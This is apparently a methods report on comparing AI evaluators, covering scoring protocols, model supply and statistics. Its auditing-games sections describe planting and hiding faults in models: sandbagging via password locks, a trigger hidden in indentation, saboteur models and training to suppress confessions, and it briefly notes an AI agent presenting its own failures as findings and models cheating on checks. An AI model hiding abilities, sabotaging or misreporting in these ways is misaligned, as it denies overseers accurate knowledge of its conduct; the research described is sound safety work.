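| 1 | Up to 13 points |
| 5 | Up to 6 points |
| 20 | Up to 3 points |

The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their study of 14 models. For this invented model, five runs would be enough to expose C's fault in the fixed stage, but not to tell whether B's methods added one point or nothing. A small trial beforehand would show the organiser how much the model's results vary between runs.

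The protocol should require two uncertainty figures, one from repeated runs, for comparing evaluators, and one from the choice of tasks, for claims about the model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. That interval describes how the model might do on a different set of similar questions. Evaluators in a comparison all use the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap between their results.

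**Failed runs.** Suppose that out of 100 attempts 60 succeed, 20 fail and 20 hit the token limit. An evaluator who counts the last group as failures reports 60%, and one who excludes them reports 75%. Singapore and Korea's joint test of office agents had a milder form of this problem. Hong and colleagues found a more embarrassing one when they asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment. It set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Human evaluators could make the same mistake. Suitable rules might be:

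- If an attempt reaches a limit that is part of the target quantity, it counts as a failure.
- If the evaluator's software or the model's service crashes, the evaluator repeats the attempt, up to a set number of times, and logs every repeat.
- If the model refuses a scored task, the attempt counts as a failure, and the evaluator also reports the number of refusals.
- If the model cheats, for instance by finding a solution file or disabling a check, the attempt counts as a failure even if the automatic check passed it.

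**Analysis plan.** *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a guide to planning evaluations, has evaluators decide and justify how they will analyse the data before they draw up the project plan. In a comparison, the analysis plan should name the main score, the outlier test, and how large a gap will count as a disagreement. Singapore and Korea's results would have looked better or worse depending on whether the analysts used the strict measure or the share of criteria met. An organiser who makes these choices after seeing the scores can unintentionally favour one evaluator.

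**Deadline and unsealing.** All evaluators should submit their scores, settings, code and full logs by the same deadline. They can also send everyone a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone changed them. This protects the evaluators from each other and from a careless or biased organiser. The organiser then opens all the submissions at once. The protocol should also bar withdrawals after the deadline, since otherwise the evaluators with the worst results could drop out and make the group look better than it was.

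### Keeping the evaluators separate

Evaluators need equal access to the model, and using the same model name doesn't guarantee it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one allows less text or stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Evaluators should therefore use the same service during the same weeks, with the same safeguards and the same access, if any, to the model's internal workings. They also need equal time and money. An organiser could let each evaluator spend its usual budget, but the results would then partly reflect how much money each one had.

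Equal conditions can still be equally bad, so the organiser also needs a minimum. One is available in AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs:

- technical access, at least the freedom to put any query to the model and ideally access to its internals;
- enough computing power for exploratory and repeated testing;
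- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- control over the scope and methods of the evaluation and over how it presents the results.

AEF-1 also covers openness about methods. The last condition it lists conflicts with a fixed protocol, where the organiser controls the methods. A fixed stage on its own therefore tests execution and isn't an independent evaluation in AEF-1's sense. Sealing submissions also temporarily limits what evaluators can publish. They should be free to present their own results and objections once the organiser has opened the submissions.

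Published reports often omit the details needed to check whether evaluators worked under similar conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from AI developers and outside organisations on how fully they described their context. Only seven included any information about access and resources, and only three included any about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The scores measure disclosure, so some of the evaluations may have been better than their reports suggest. An organiser can collect the information directly by requiring every participant to declare its funding, its ties to the developer and any earlier work with the model.

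Until they submit, evaluators should not discuss the exercise with each other. If one has a question, it asks the organiser, who sends the answer to everyone. One administrator gives each evaluator a code and keeps the key, so that the people who grade and analyse the results don't know whose they are. This arrangement keeps most of the knowledge apart:

| Information | Evaluators before submission | Graders and analysts | Administrator |
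|---|---|---|---|
| Target quantity and rules for failed runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other evaluators' methods and results | No | Only under codes, after the deadline | Sealed until the deadline |
| Which evaluator has which code | Own code only | No | Yes |
| The expected result, if the organiser has one | No | Not until grading is finished | No |

Even when evaluators are identified only by codes, a grader who knows the field may recognise one from its software or style of prompting. Stripping names and formatting from the transcripts helps, but takes some work.

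Scores that the developer has already published can also make evaluators' results less independent. The network's guidance recommends comparing early results with these scores and investigating large discrepancies, which can reveal a problem with how the model is being served. But if every evaluator adjusts its set-up until its score is close to the developer's, the evaluators' scores will also be close to each other. The organiser can avoid this by using unpublished tasks for the scored part and supplying a few practice tasks with known results for checking the connection to the model.

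Shared tools have a similar effect. The same guidance favours established harnesses such as Inspect and Moonshot, which reduce the risk of errors in home-made code, but evaluators who share a harness or judge model also share its faults. Evaluators can still use common tools, but each should list its harness, judge model and any borrowed code or prompts so that the analysts can account for the overlap.

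The strongest objection to this separation is that evaluators learn a lot from working together. In the 2024 pilot, the teams found Singapore's parsing and token-limit problems by sharing code and reading transcripts, which a no-contact rule would have prevented while the tests were running. But the corrected score was no longer independent. Submitting scores before sharing logs solves this. Evaluators can then debug together, and the organiser publishes both the corrected score and the original, which shows what a client would have received from that evaluator working alone.

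This order causes a problem when an evaluator discovers a broken task halfway through. In the fixed stage, the organiser should correct the task for everyone, because it supplied the faulty instructions. In the free stage, noticing faults is part of what is being tested, so the evaluator should report the fault only to the organiser and explain in its submission how it dealt with it. The others may waste some effort on that task, but this seems acceptable because it lets the organiser find out which of them would have noticed the fault on their own.

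### What evaluators agree and disagree on

The network's statement came out of workshops in San Diego in late 2025 and covers eight areas of consensus, several of which support the rules above. Members agree that evaluators should specify their objectives before they start, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty. They also want quality checks, such as reading transcripts, even when resources are short. These are good general practices, but they don't address how to keep evaluators separate or when to unseal results.

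The members did not settle whether evaluations need a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritise when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models.

Disclosure is the most awkward of these for a comparison, because the plan to share logs afterwards depends on it. Logs from tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may be dangerous to publish, and publishing tasks lets developers train on them, which spoils the tasks for later rounds. ISED proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. Following this approach, an organiser could let participants see each other's full logs under a confidentiality agreement and give the public only scores and a general description of the tasks.

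Evaluators also disagree about how to work within a limited budget. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute recommends deciding first which results would change someone's decision, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The Princeton researchers criticised NIST's draft guidance for treating the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. In its later guidance, the network still tells evaluators to balance the number of runs against their budget. The Princeton position is safer for comparing evaluators, because if each does only a single run, nobody can tell whether a discrepancy comes from carelessness or chance.

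*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a broader attempt to find common ground. The researchers systematically reviewed the literature on AI evaluation and condensed it into a framework of useful practices. They then put the framework to experts in a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Two reviewers worked on every step of the literature review, but the researchers acknowledge that it depended on subjective judgement and may under-represent newer or marginal views because it favoured highly cited work. The Delphi study was still in progress when they wrote, so the framework is based on recommendations in the literature and does not yet reflect what the experts agreed on.

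## Supplying the test models

Results can be useless if the evaluators unknowingly test slightly different models, even when the protocol defines the target quantity exactly. The organiser has to make sure that everyone receives the same model and that it doesn't change until the last evaluator has finished. In a proficiency test, the organiser also needs to know the right answer, which is harder.

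### Uniformity and stability

ISO/IEC's standard for proficiency testing requires organisers to check, in every round, that their items are uniform and stable enough not to affect anyone's assessment. They normally do this after packaging the items in their final form, because packaging can alter them. If an item changes during the round, the organiser has to measure the change and allow for it in the uncertainty of the assigned value or in the pass criteria.

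An AI model is easier to copy than a blood sample. The organiser can freeze the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and publish a hash of the files so evaluators can confirm their copies match. The hash should also cover the default settings and the chat template, which formats a conversation before the model processes it, because changing either can change the model's answers even when the weights are identical.

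If the model runs on a company's service, evaluators never see its files. They can ask for a pinned version, meaning a dated version that the company promises not to change. But the company may still change the software or hardware that runs it, and a hash of the weights wouldn't reveal such a change.

The organiser therefore also needs to check how the model behaves once it is "in its packaging". Each evaluator can run a short set of check questions before and after its tests, through the same connection it uses for the tests. Comparing the first checks across evaluators shows whether the model is uniform, and comparing each evaluator's two checks shows whether it is stable.

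Suppose a check has 100 questions, each asked ten times, and the model gets about half of the answers right. By the earlier calculation for the number of runs, the gap between two checks has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points. A gap of more than 4.4 points would arise by chance at most one time in twenty, so it justifies a second run and then an investigation. Questions that the model always answers correctly are of little use, because a slightly degraded model would probably answer them correctly too.

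### The same model from different providers

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, which anyone may download. Epoch AI compared these providers while keeping everything else constant, and reported the results in its Gradient Updates newsletter. It ran five open-weight models, including gpt-oss 120B, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 235B, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs. It also ran GLM-4.6 on tau-bench Retail, a simulated customer-service test.

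On GPQA-Diamond, every model's score depended on the provider, though by different amounts. Epoch found several kinds of error:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived. This mainly affected six of them, especially for GLM-4.6.
- Three returned empty or cut-off answers before the model had reached its token limit.
- Three allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Others had openly stated limits that were too low for the test, and Epoch dropped them. The model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly.
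- One provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the right setting for reasoning effort from the intermediary service OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three levels of effort.
- A few answers hit a ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then scored it as wrong, so part of the gap between providers reflects unreliable service. An organiser could remove most of that part by telling evaluators to repeat crashed attempts. Cut-off answers and ignored settings are more dangerous, because they can look like ordinary mistakes by the model. The check questions should include some that need very long answers and some that the model should do better on at higher reasoning effort.

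Providers also served GLM-4.6, the newer model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This is a problem for comparing evaluators, since clients mostly want new models tested. The programming interface can also affect scores. Epoch cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through the company's own interface than through the common OpenAI-style one. The protocol should name the model version, the provider, the interface and any intermediary.

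### Copies, hosted access and on-site access

The organiser can send evaluators copies of the weights, let them query a model that runs elsewhere, or have them work on site using the organiser's machines.

| | Copy of the weights | Hosted interface | On-site access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model is the same | File hash and check questions | Check questions and the host's word | File hash and check questions |
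| Access to the model's internal workings | Full, including further training | Only what the host offers | Can be full |
| Likely cause of unwanted differences | Each evaluator's own hardware and software | Outages, heavy traffic and silent updates | Short visits and unfamiliar tools |
| Can the organiser withdraw the model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the host see the evaluator's tasks? | No | Usually | Possibly |

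Giving each evaluator a copy of the model works well when the comparison uses an ordinary open-weight model. The organiser can package the weights with the software that runs them, which removes many of the differences between providers. Evaluators should still run the check questions, because Epoch found that even the way a model is divided among several processors has a small but measurable effect.

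A hosted model is better if the organiser wants to hide how it changed the model. An evaluator with a copy may recognise the public model that the organiser started from and compare the two sets of weights to find the changes. Safety is another reason to host the model, because ISO/IEC requires safe handling of hazardous test items, and a model trained to sabotage its users' work arguably counts as one. The best host is the organiser or a neutral institute. According to Epoch, a developer's own service is a natural reference for how a model should perform, but it often gives weaker data security guarantees than other providers, so evaluators may not want to send it their private tasks.

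On-site access protects the weights and still lets evaluators study the model's internal workings. But it costs more, and an evaluator that can't use its usual tools may do worse than it would for a client.

### How the organiser can know the right answer

ISO/IEC lists the usual ways to obtain an assigned value. An organiser may know the value because it made the item, take it from a certified reference material, have one laboratory measure it, or use a consensus of expert laboratories or of the participants. AI has no certified reference materials yet, but it has equivalents for all the other methods.

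An organiser that plants a behaviour in a model knows what it trained the model to do. This is the only approach that doesn't rely on somebody else's evaluation, and it works for both abilities and hidden tendencies. For example, researchers can "password-lock" a model by training it to do badly unless the prompt contains a certain string. The model's score with the password is then the score that good elicitation should be able to reach without it. However, planted behaviours may not resemble the faults that arise in ordinary training.

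A reference evaluator is a trusted organisation that tests the model first, ideally with more time and better access than the participants will have. This approach works for any model, including the newest. But the reference evaluator's mistakes become the official answer, and a participant that elicits the model's capabilities better than the reference evaluator did will appear to be wrong.

Expert consensus protects against one evaluator's mistake but not against errors that the experts share. For categorical results, ISO/IEC gives the example of accepting a consensus only if at least 80% of participants agree. An organiser could apply this threshold to a question like "does this model deceive its users?" and drop the item if too few experts agree.

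Sometimes the answer emerges after the evaluation, when users discover a fault that some evaluators had reported and others had missed. This is the most realistic evidence, but it can arrive years later, when the evaluators have changed their staff and methods. A discovered fault shows that an evaluator missed something, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that a warning was false, especially if the developer fixed the problem because of the warning. An organiser can prepare for such discoveries by keeping sealed predictions from each round.

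### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model on documents about errors in reward models, the AI models that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model began to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, including things its training had never rewarded. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

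Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model through an interface and did not find the objective.

Since only one team had limited access, it may have failed for lack of either access or skill. Later work with AI agents suggests the cause was access. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that won the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and 42% of the time when many copies ran in parallel and pooled their findings. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the win rates may be inflated.

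Testing evaluators on one model with one fault reveals little about evaluators in general, and later researchers have built larger sets. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some flatter their users, others invent citations about AI safety, and others quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it.

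To plant a behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, training the existing model further on a small, specialised set of data. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving this way. The resulting models often confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected the questions that had drawn confessions and trained the models not to confess in response. One version of this training used only examples of good answers, while the other also penalised confessions.

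An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the test model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examine the model's internal workings did less well, a result that should be weighed against that of the earlier game.

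The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. If an organiser gave two equally good evaluators models with the same fault but different training, one evaluator could appear twice as good as the other.

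### Why some models must be clean

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but an evaluator that called every model faulty would be right every time. To count false alarms, an organiser has to include clean models and not tell the evaluators how many there are.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team prepared five models for a blue team to examine. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid their true ability during tests. The red team had password-locked them and trained them to imitate a weaker model. The other three were clean, though some had odd habits added to cause confusion. One overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic. The third was a small model with extra layers that did nothing,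 which made it seem suspiciously weak for its size.

The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase. It flagged four models, of which only one was sandbagging, and was more than 90% confident in flagging each of the three clean ones. The only model it cleared for release was the other sandbagger. Without the clean models, the blue team would have appeared to catch half of the faults, when its suspicions clearly did not distinguish sandbagging models from clean ones.

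In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example of a task restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that task, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But the training sometimes improved clean models too. The team also reversed its correct verdict on the sandbagger it had caught earlier, and ended with two correct verdicts out of five. The red team had designed the odd habits to mislead, so false alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary work. Taylor and colleagues also note that they had too few models to estimate error rates. The number of models an organiser needs depends on how it will score the results.

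Anthropic had more success with easier targets. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to evade audits, and added two clean versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each version. A human auditor then reviewed the results and correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence for the others was lost among thousands of conversations.

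The clean versions in that game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say that if they had used a released model as the clean one, anyone could have picked out the saboteurs from their average scores. Clean models therefore need extra training similar to that of the faulty ones, but with harmless content. Otherwise, evaluators only have to detect the extra training.

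The original model may already have faults. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove existing quirks from Llama, so an auditor could find a real problem that nobody had planted. An organiser should have a panel check such findings before counting them as false alarms. The organiser can call a model "clean" only in the sense that they planted nothing in it and have found nothing serious.

### Are planted faults too easy to find, or too hard?

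The main objection to planted behaviours is that success in finding them may not carry over to natural faults. There is good evidence that planted behaviours can be artificially easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals by running each pair on random web text and measuring the differences in their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Even on the first five tokens of unrelated text, these differences hinted at the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

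This trick requires the original model, which an organiser can keep secret. The rules of the UK game, for example, forbade the blue team to work out which models the red team had started from. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour.

That remedy has proved unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. Within each group, they adjusted training so that models showed the quirk about equally often. Across eight comparisons using one detection method, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

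The training method mattered more. In models trained directly, that detection method identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. Szablewski and colleagues also had clean models of a different family learn from those models' answers. The new models showed the quirk about as often, but the detection method identified it only 16% of the time. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers built them into the original training instead of adding them afterwards. Since natural faults presumably arise during original training too, this suggests the usual planted faults are too easy to find. But the models were tiny by current standards and the quirks were trivial, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models with dangerous faults.

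Planting a fault can also damage the model, which makes the fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models had learned to answer only yes or no, and gave no explanation when an auditor asked for one. Their conversation quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. In a separate check of 19 models with the quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one method of reading a model's activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

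The UK game was hard for a different reason. Its red team trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so they never had to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that decided by itself to sandbag might leave a written trace. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than natural sandbaggers, which might resist. The same test model can therefore be unusually hard for one method and unusually easy for another.

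How hard a planted fault is to find depends heavily on the training method the organiser uses to plant it. An evaluator that finds 80% of planted faults won't necessarily find 80% of natural ones, and no simple correction converts one rate into the other. The training method can also affect how evaluators rank, because an evaluator that relies on one tool may do well with one method and badly with another. It is safer to plant each fault by several methods and give every evaluator the full set of models. If an evaluator then repeatedly misses faults that others find, across all the methods, the training method is unlikely to be the reason.

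Before sending out a test model, the organiser should also check the planting itself. Combining the criteria of Wang and colleagues with the rules of the UK game gives a reasonable list:

- The model shows the behaviour reliably when it should, and rarely otherwise. For sandbagging, the UK game required the password to raise the score on at least one test by 10 points or more.
- Its general knowledge and conversation are close to the original's. The UK game allowed clean models to lose no more than five points on any test in the game.
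- Its written reasoning looks normal. If a judge model tries to tell the test model's reasoning from the original's, it should be right only about half the time.
- Its activations on unrelated text don't give the fault away.

If a model fails the later checks, Wang and colleagues suggest blending it with the original. Each new weight is (1 − q) times the original weight plus q times the trained one, where q lies between 0 and 1. The fault is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. The organiser looks for a value of q at which the model seems normal but still has the fault. Wang and colleagues also recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of good examples alone, and advise against routinely mixing in ordinary conversations.

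An organiser can use a fault that a developer introduced for its own reasons instead of planting one. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they have the information. The researchers generated 20 answers to each of 90 questions from an uncensored model, extracted the individual facts, and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model. This gave them more than 1,500 facts for scoring the censored models' answers.

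None of the techniques tried removed all the false answers, so the test is hard enough to separate good evaluators from weak ones. But its answer key comes from other AI models, which makes it a reference evaluator's result that may share those models' errors. The test models are also widely known to censor such subjects, so the test can show how well an evaluator draws out concealed information, but not whether it would have suspected the concealment. The test would work best alongside planted faults.

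### Leaks and reuse

A planted behaviour is only useful while it is secret. ISO/IEC requires organisers to have a policy that prevents participants from gaining an advantage by learning assigned values early, and a plan for dealing with collusion. An AI model's files can also reveal the answer. A configuration file may name the original model, and a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) may contain the trigger. The UK blue team could read every prompt, so the red team hid one trigger in the indentation of the tool descriptions. The model performed normally with two-space indents and sandbagged with the usual four.

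The UK game also required blue-team members to disclose any accidental exposure to the answer. An organiser should adopt this rule and make disclosure easy, for example by letting the evaluator replace the person concerned, so that people have less reason to keep quiet.

Human auditors can't repeat a game, because they remember the answer. Explaining the results helps participants learn from their mistakes, but the organiser then can't test them on the same model again. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic and Sheshadri et al. used them for repeated trials. But a new agent may have been trained on text about an old game. The models from AuditBench, the UK game and *The Model Organism Lottery* are public, so they are good for practice but poor for a scored test.

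Reusing the method for training a test model is safer than reusing the model itself. An organiser could keep its training software, change the behaviour and the original model, and produce a new set for each round at moderate cost. It could also leave one or two models out of the debriefing and use them again, to see whether evaluators have improved on the same problem. ISO/IEC requires organisers to confirm the properties of any retained item before they send it out again. For a frozen model, this means checking the hash, rerunning the check questions and making sure that the trigger still works with the current software.

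## Scoring results against a reference value

When the organiser knows the right answer, an evaluator's error is its reported result minus that answer. If a password-locked model completes 70% of the tasks with its password, and an evaluator without the password reports 65%, the error is −5 percentage points. The organiser can judge the size of this error in two ways. The z-score compares it with the error clients can tolerate, given how they will use the result, and the zeta score compares it with the evaluator's stated uncertainty.

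### The z-score

z = (result − assigned value) / permitted standard deviation

If the organiser permits a standard deviation of 4 points, the evaluator above gets a z-score of −5/4, or −1.25. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* gives the usual limits, which ignore the sign:

- A score of up to 2 is acceptable.
- A score between 2 and 3 is a warning.
- A score of 3 or more means the evaluator should find the cause and fix it.

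These limits come from the normal distribution. An unbiased evaluator whose results vary by exactly the permitted standard deviation will score beyond 2 about one time in 20, and beyond 3 about three times in 1,000. Over ten independent scores, such an evaluator has a 37% chance of going beyond 2 at least once, so a single warning means little. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, say that a score of 2.9 should be almost as worrying as 3.1. They also advise against ranking participants, because ranks change much more between rounds than scores do.

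The permitted standard deviation should depend on the decisions clients make. Suppose a client will pay for extra safeguards if a model can complete more than 80% of the tasks, and the true figure is 70%. An unbiased evaluator with a standard deviation of 4 points will wrongly report more than 80% about once in 160 evaluations. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it will do so about once in six. More accurate testing costs more, so Thompson and colleagues recommend balancing that cost against the cost of wrong decisions. They also want the organiser to announce the permitted standard deviation before the round, so that participants can check whether their methods are good enough.

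A score based on the participants' own spread only shows who is out of line with the others. The textbook z-score works this way. As NIST's *ISO 13528 ZSCORE* explains, the analyst subtracts the sample's average and divides by its standard deviation. The Analytical Methods Committee's *How to combine proficiency test results with your own uncertainty estimate* (2000) points out that about 95% of participants will then get a satisfactory score, whether or not their work is good enough for clients.

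In a group of n participants, the largest possible textbook z-score is (n − 1)/√n. With three participants the maximum is 1.15, so nobody can get even a warning, however wrong they are. A score above 2 requires at least six participants, and a score above 3 at least eleven.

### The zeta score

zeta = (result − assigned value) / √(result's uncertainty² + assigned value's uncertainty²)

Both uncertainties are standard uncertainties, meaning they are expressed as standard deviations. The evaluator states its own, and the organiser calculates the one for the assigned value. For the password-locked model, the organiser could run the tasks 20 times with the password. By the earlier calculation for a 70% success rate, the average of those runs would have an uncertainty of at most about 1 point.

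The limits of 2 and 3 apply to zeta scores too. Here are four invented evaluators, with an assigned value of 70 ± 1 and a permitted standard deviation of 4:

| Evaluator | Result and stated uncertainty | z | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 ± 2 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| B | 65 ± 1 | −1.25 | −3.5 |
| C | 54 ± 10 | −4.0 | −1.6 |
| D | 54 ± 2 | −4.0 | −7.2 |

An evaluator gets a good z-score if its result is close to the reference value, and a good zeta score if its error is within the uncertainty it stated. B's result is accurate enough for clients, but B understated its uncertainty. C and D made the same large error, and C passes on zeta only because it stated an uncertainty of 10 points. C's report would have been honest but of little use to a client who needed to know whether the model was above 80%.

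Chemists are wary of zeta scores for this reason. Thompson and colleagues say organisers shouldn't normally issue them, because a score of −3.7 could come from a large error with a large uncertainty or a small error with a small one. The Analytical Methods Committee adds that organisers can't control whether participants submit appropriate uncertainties.

The case for using zeta scores is stronger in AI than in chemistry. Chemistry schemes assume that all participants work to roughly the same accuracy, but AI evaluators have no such shared standard. Clients also see the stated uncertainty and may rely on it. An organiser could therefore issue both scores but treat only the z-score as evidence of accuracy. It could also reject any stated uncertainty larger than the permitted standard deviation, which would have ruled out C's. If an evaluator's zeta scores stay close to zero round after round,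 it is probably overstating its uncertainty.

The assigned value can also be too uncertain to use. Eurachem's leaflet sets the limit at 0.3 times the permitted standard deviation, or 1.2 points in this example. Above that, it recommends a modified score, z′, which includes the assigned value's uncertainty in the denominator. Thompson and colleagues reject z′ because its scores look normal and so hide how uncertain the assigned value is. They would label the scores provisional or, if the uncertainty is much too large, withhold them. Their approach suits AI better because a reference evaluator's result may be very uncertain, and participants should know that.

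### Separating evaluators from runs

A z-score applies to one evaluator. To find out how much evaluators in general differ, an organiser has to separate their consistent differences from the scatter between runs. Each result is the sum of three parts:

result = overall average + evaluator's own deviation + scatter in that run

If the deviations and the scatter are independent, their variances add up:

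reproducibility variance = between-evaluator variance + within-evaluator variance

The introduction's example with three evaluators used this split. In general, the within-evaluator variance is the average variance of each evaluator's repeated runs, and 1/n of it remains in an average of n runs:

variance of the evaluators' averages = between-evaluator variance + within-evaluator variance / n

The organiser subtracts the last term to get the between-evaluator variance. If the result is negative, which can happen by chance, the organiser sets it to zero. The subtraction is simplest when every evaluator does the same number of runs, as in the basic experiment that ISO (2019) describes for laboratories.

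For example, the SQuAD 2.0 scores in the institutes' 2024 pilot were 82.7 for the US, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. Their mean is 77.8, and their deviations from it are about 4.9, −0.3 and −4.5. The squares of these deviations add up to 44.3. Dividing by two (one less than the number of evaluators) gives a variance of 22.2, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 4.7.

The pilot's report includes no repeated runs, but it gives uncertainties of 0.3 for the US and 0.4 for the UK. Their squares average 0.125. If we use that as the within-evaluator variance, subtracting it from the total variance of 22.2 leaves about 22, so more than 99% of the variance is between evaluators. The US and UK scores were also 9.4 points apart, about 19 times their combined uncertainty of √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5.

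The stated uncertainties are small because they cover only the choice of questions. For a score of p on n questions, the standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) is about √(p(1 − p)/n). *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced *SQuAD 2.0*, lists 11,873 development questions. With that n, the formula gives 0.35 points for the US and 0.41 for the UK, close to the stated figures. Neither figure accounts for the effect of changing the prompt, and the teams deliberately used different prompts. The standard deviation of 4.7 therefore mostly measures how much the choice of prompt can change the score, and evaluators who had agreed on a target quantity would probably have differed less.

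In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same weakness in tests of safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors, which ignore the choice of prompt and judge model, were 53% to 70% too small. Adding questions made the problem worse, because it reduced the stated uncertainty but not the error from the prompt or judge.

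The main sources of variance depend on the test. On a safety benchmark with three judge models, Messing attributes 73% of the variance in the average score to the judges, including how they responded to particular items and prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for under 3%. An evaluator can identify the main sources by running a small trial with several prompts and judges. On the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. An evaluator that did this could state a more realistic uncertainty and would get fairer zeta scores.

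### How many evaluators?

Three evaluators are too few to show how much evaluators generally differ. If results follow a normal distribution, GraphPad's *Confidence interval of a standard deviation* gives a 95% interval of 0.52 to 6.29 times the standard deviation observed in a sample of three. For the SQuAD scores, which have an observed standard deviation of 4.7 points, the interval is about 2.5 to 30 points. The table shows what the interval would be with more evaluators if the observed standard deviation stayed the same.

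| Evaluators | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 to 30 |
| 5 | 2.8 to 14 |
| 10 | 3.2 to 8.6 |
| 25 | 3.7 to 6.5 |
| 50 | 4.0 to 5.9 |

The upper limit of 30 is unrealistic because scores between 0 and 100 can't follow a normal distribution that wide. But the pilot can't distinguish a field in which evaluators typically differ by 3 points from one in which they differ by 10. More runs by the same three institutes wouldn't help, since nearly all of the variance is between institutes.

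An organiser who wants a usable estimate needs at least ten evaluators and preferably 25. No joint exercise by government AI institutes has had more than three institutes running the same test. ISO (2023) describes designs that need fewer laboratories, but no design can remove the problem when there are only two or three. The shortage matters less if a handful of evaluators do all the work in a specialised field and all of them take part, because their spread then describes the whole field and the organiser doesn't have to generalise to anyone else.

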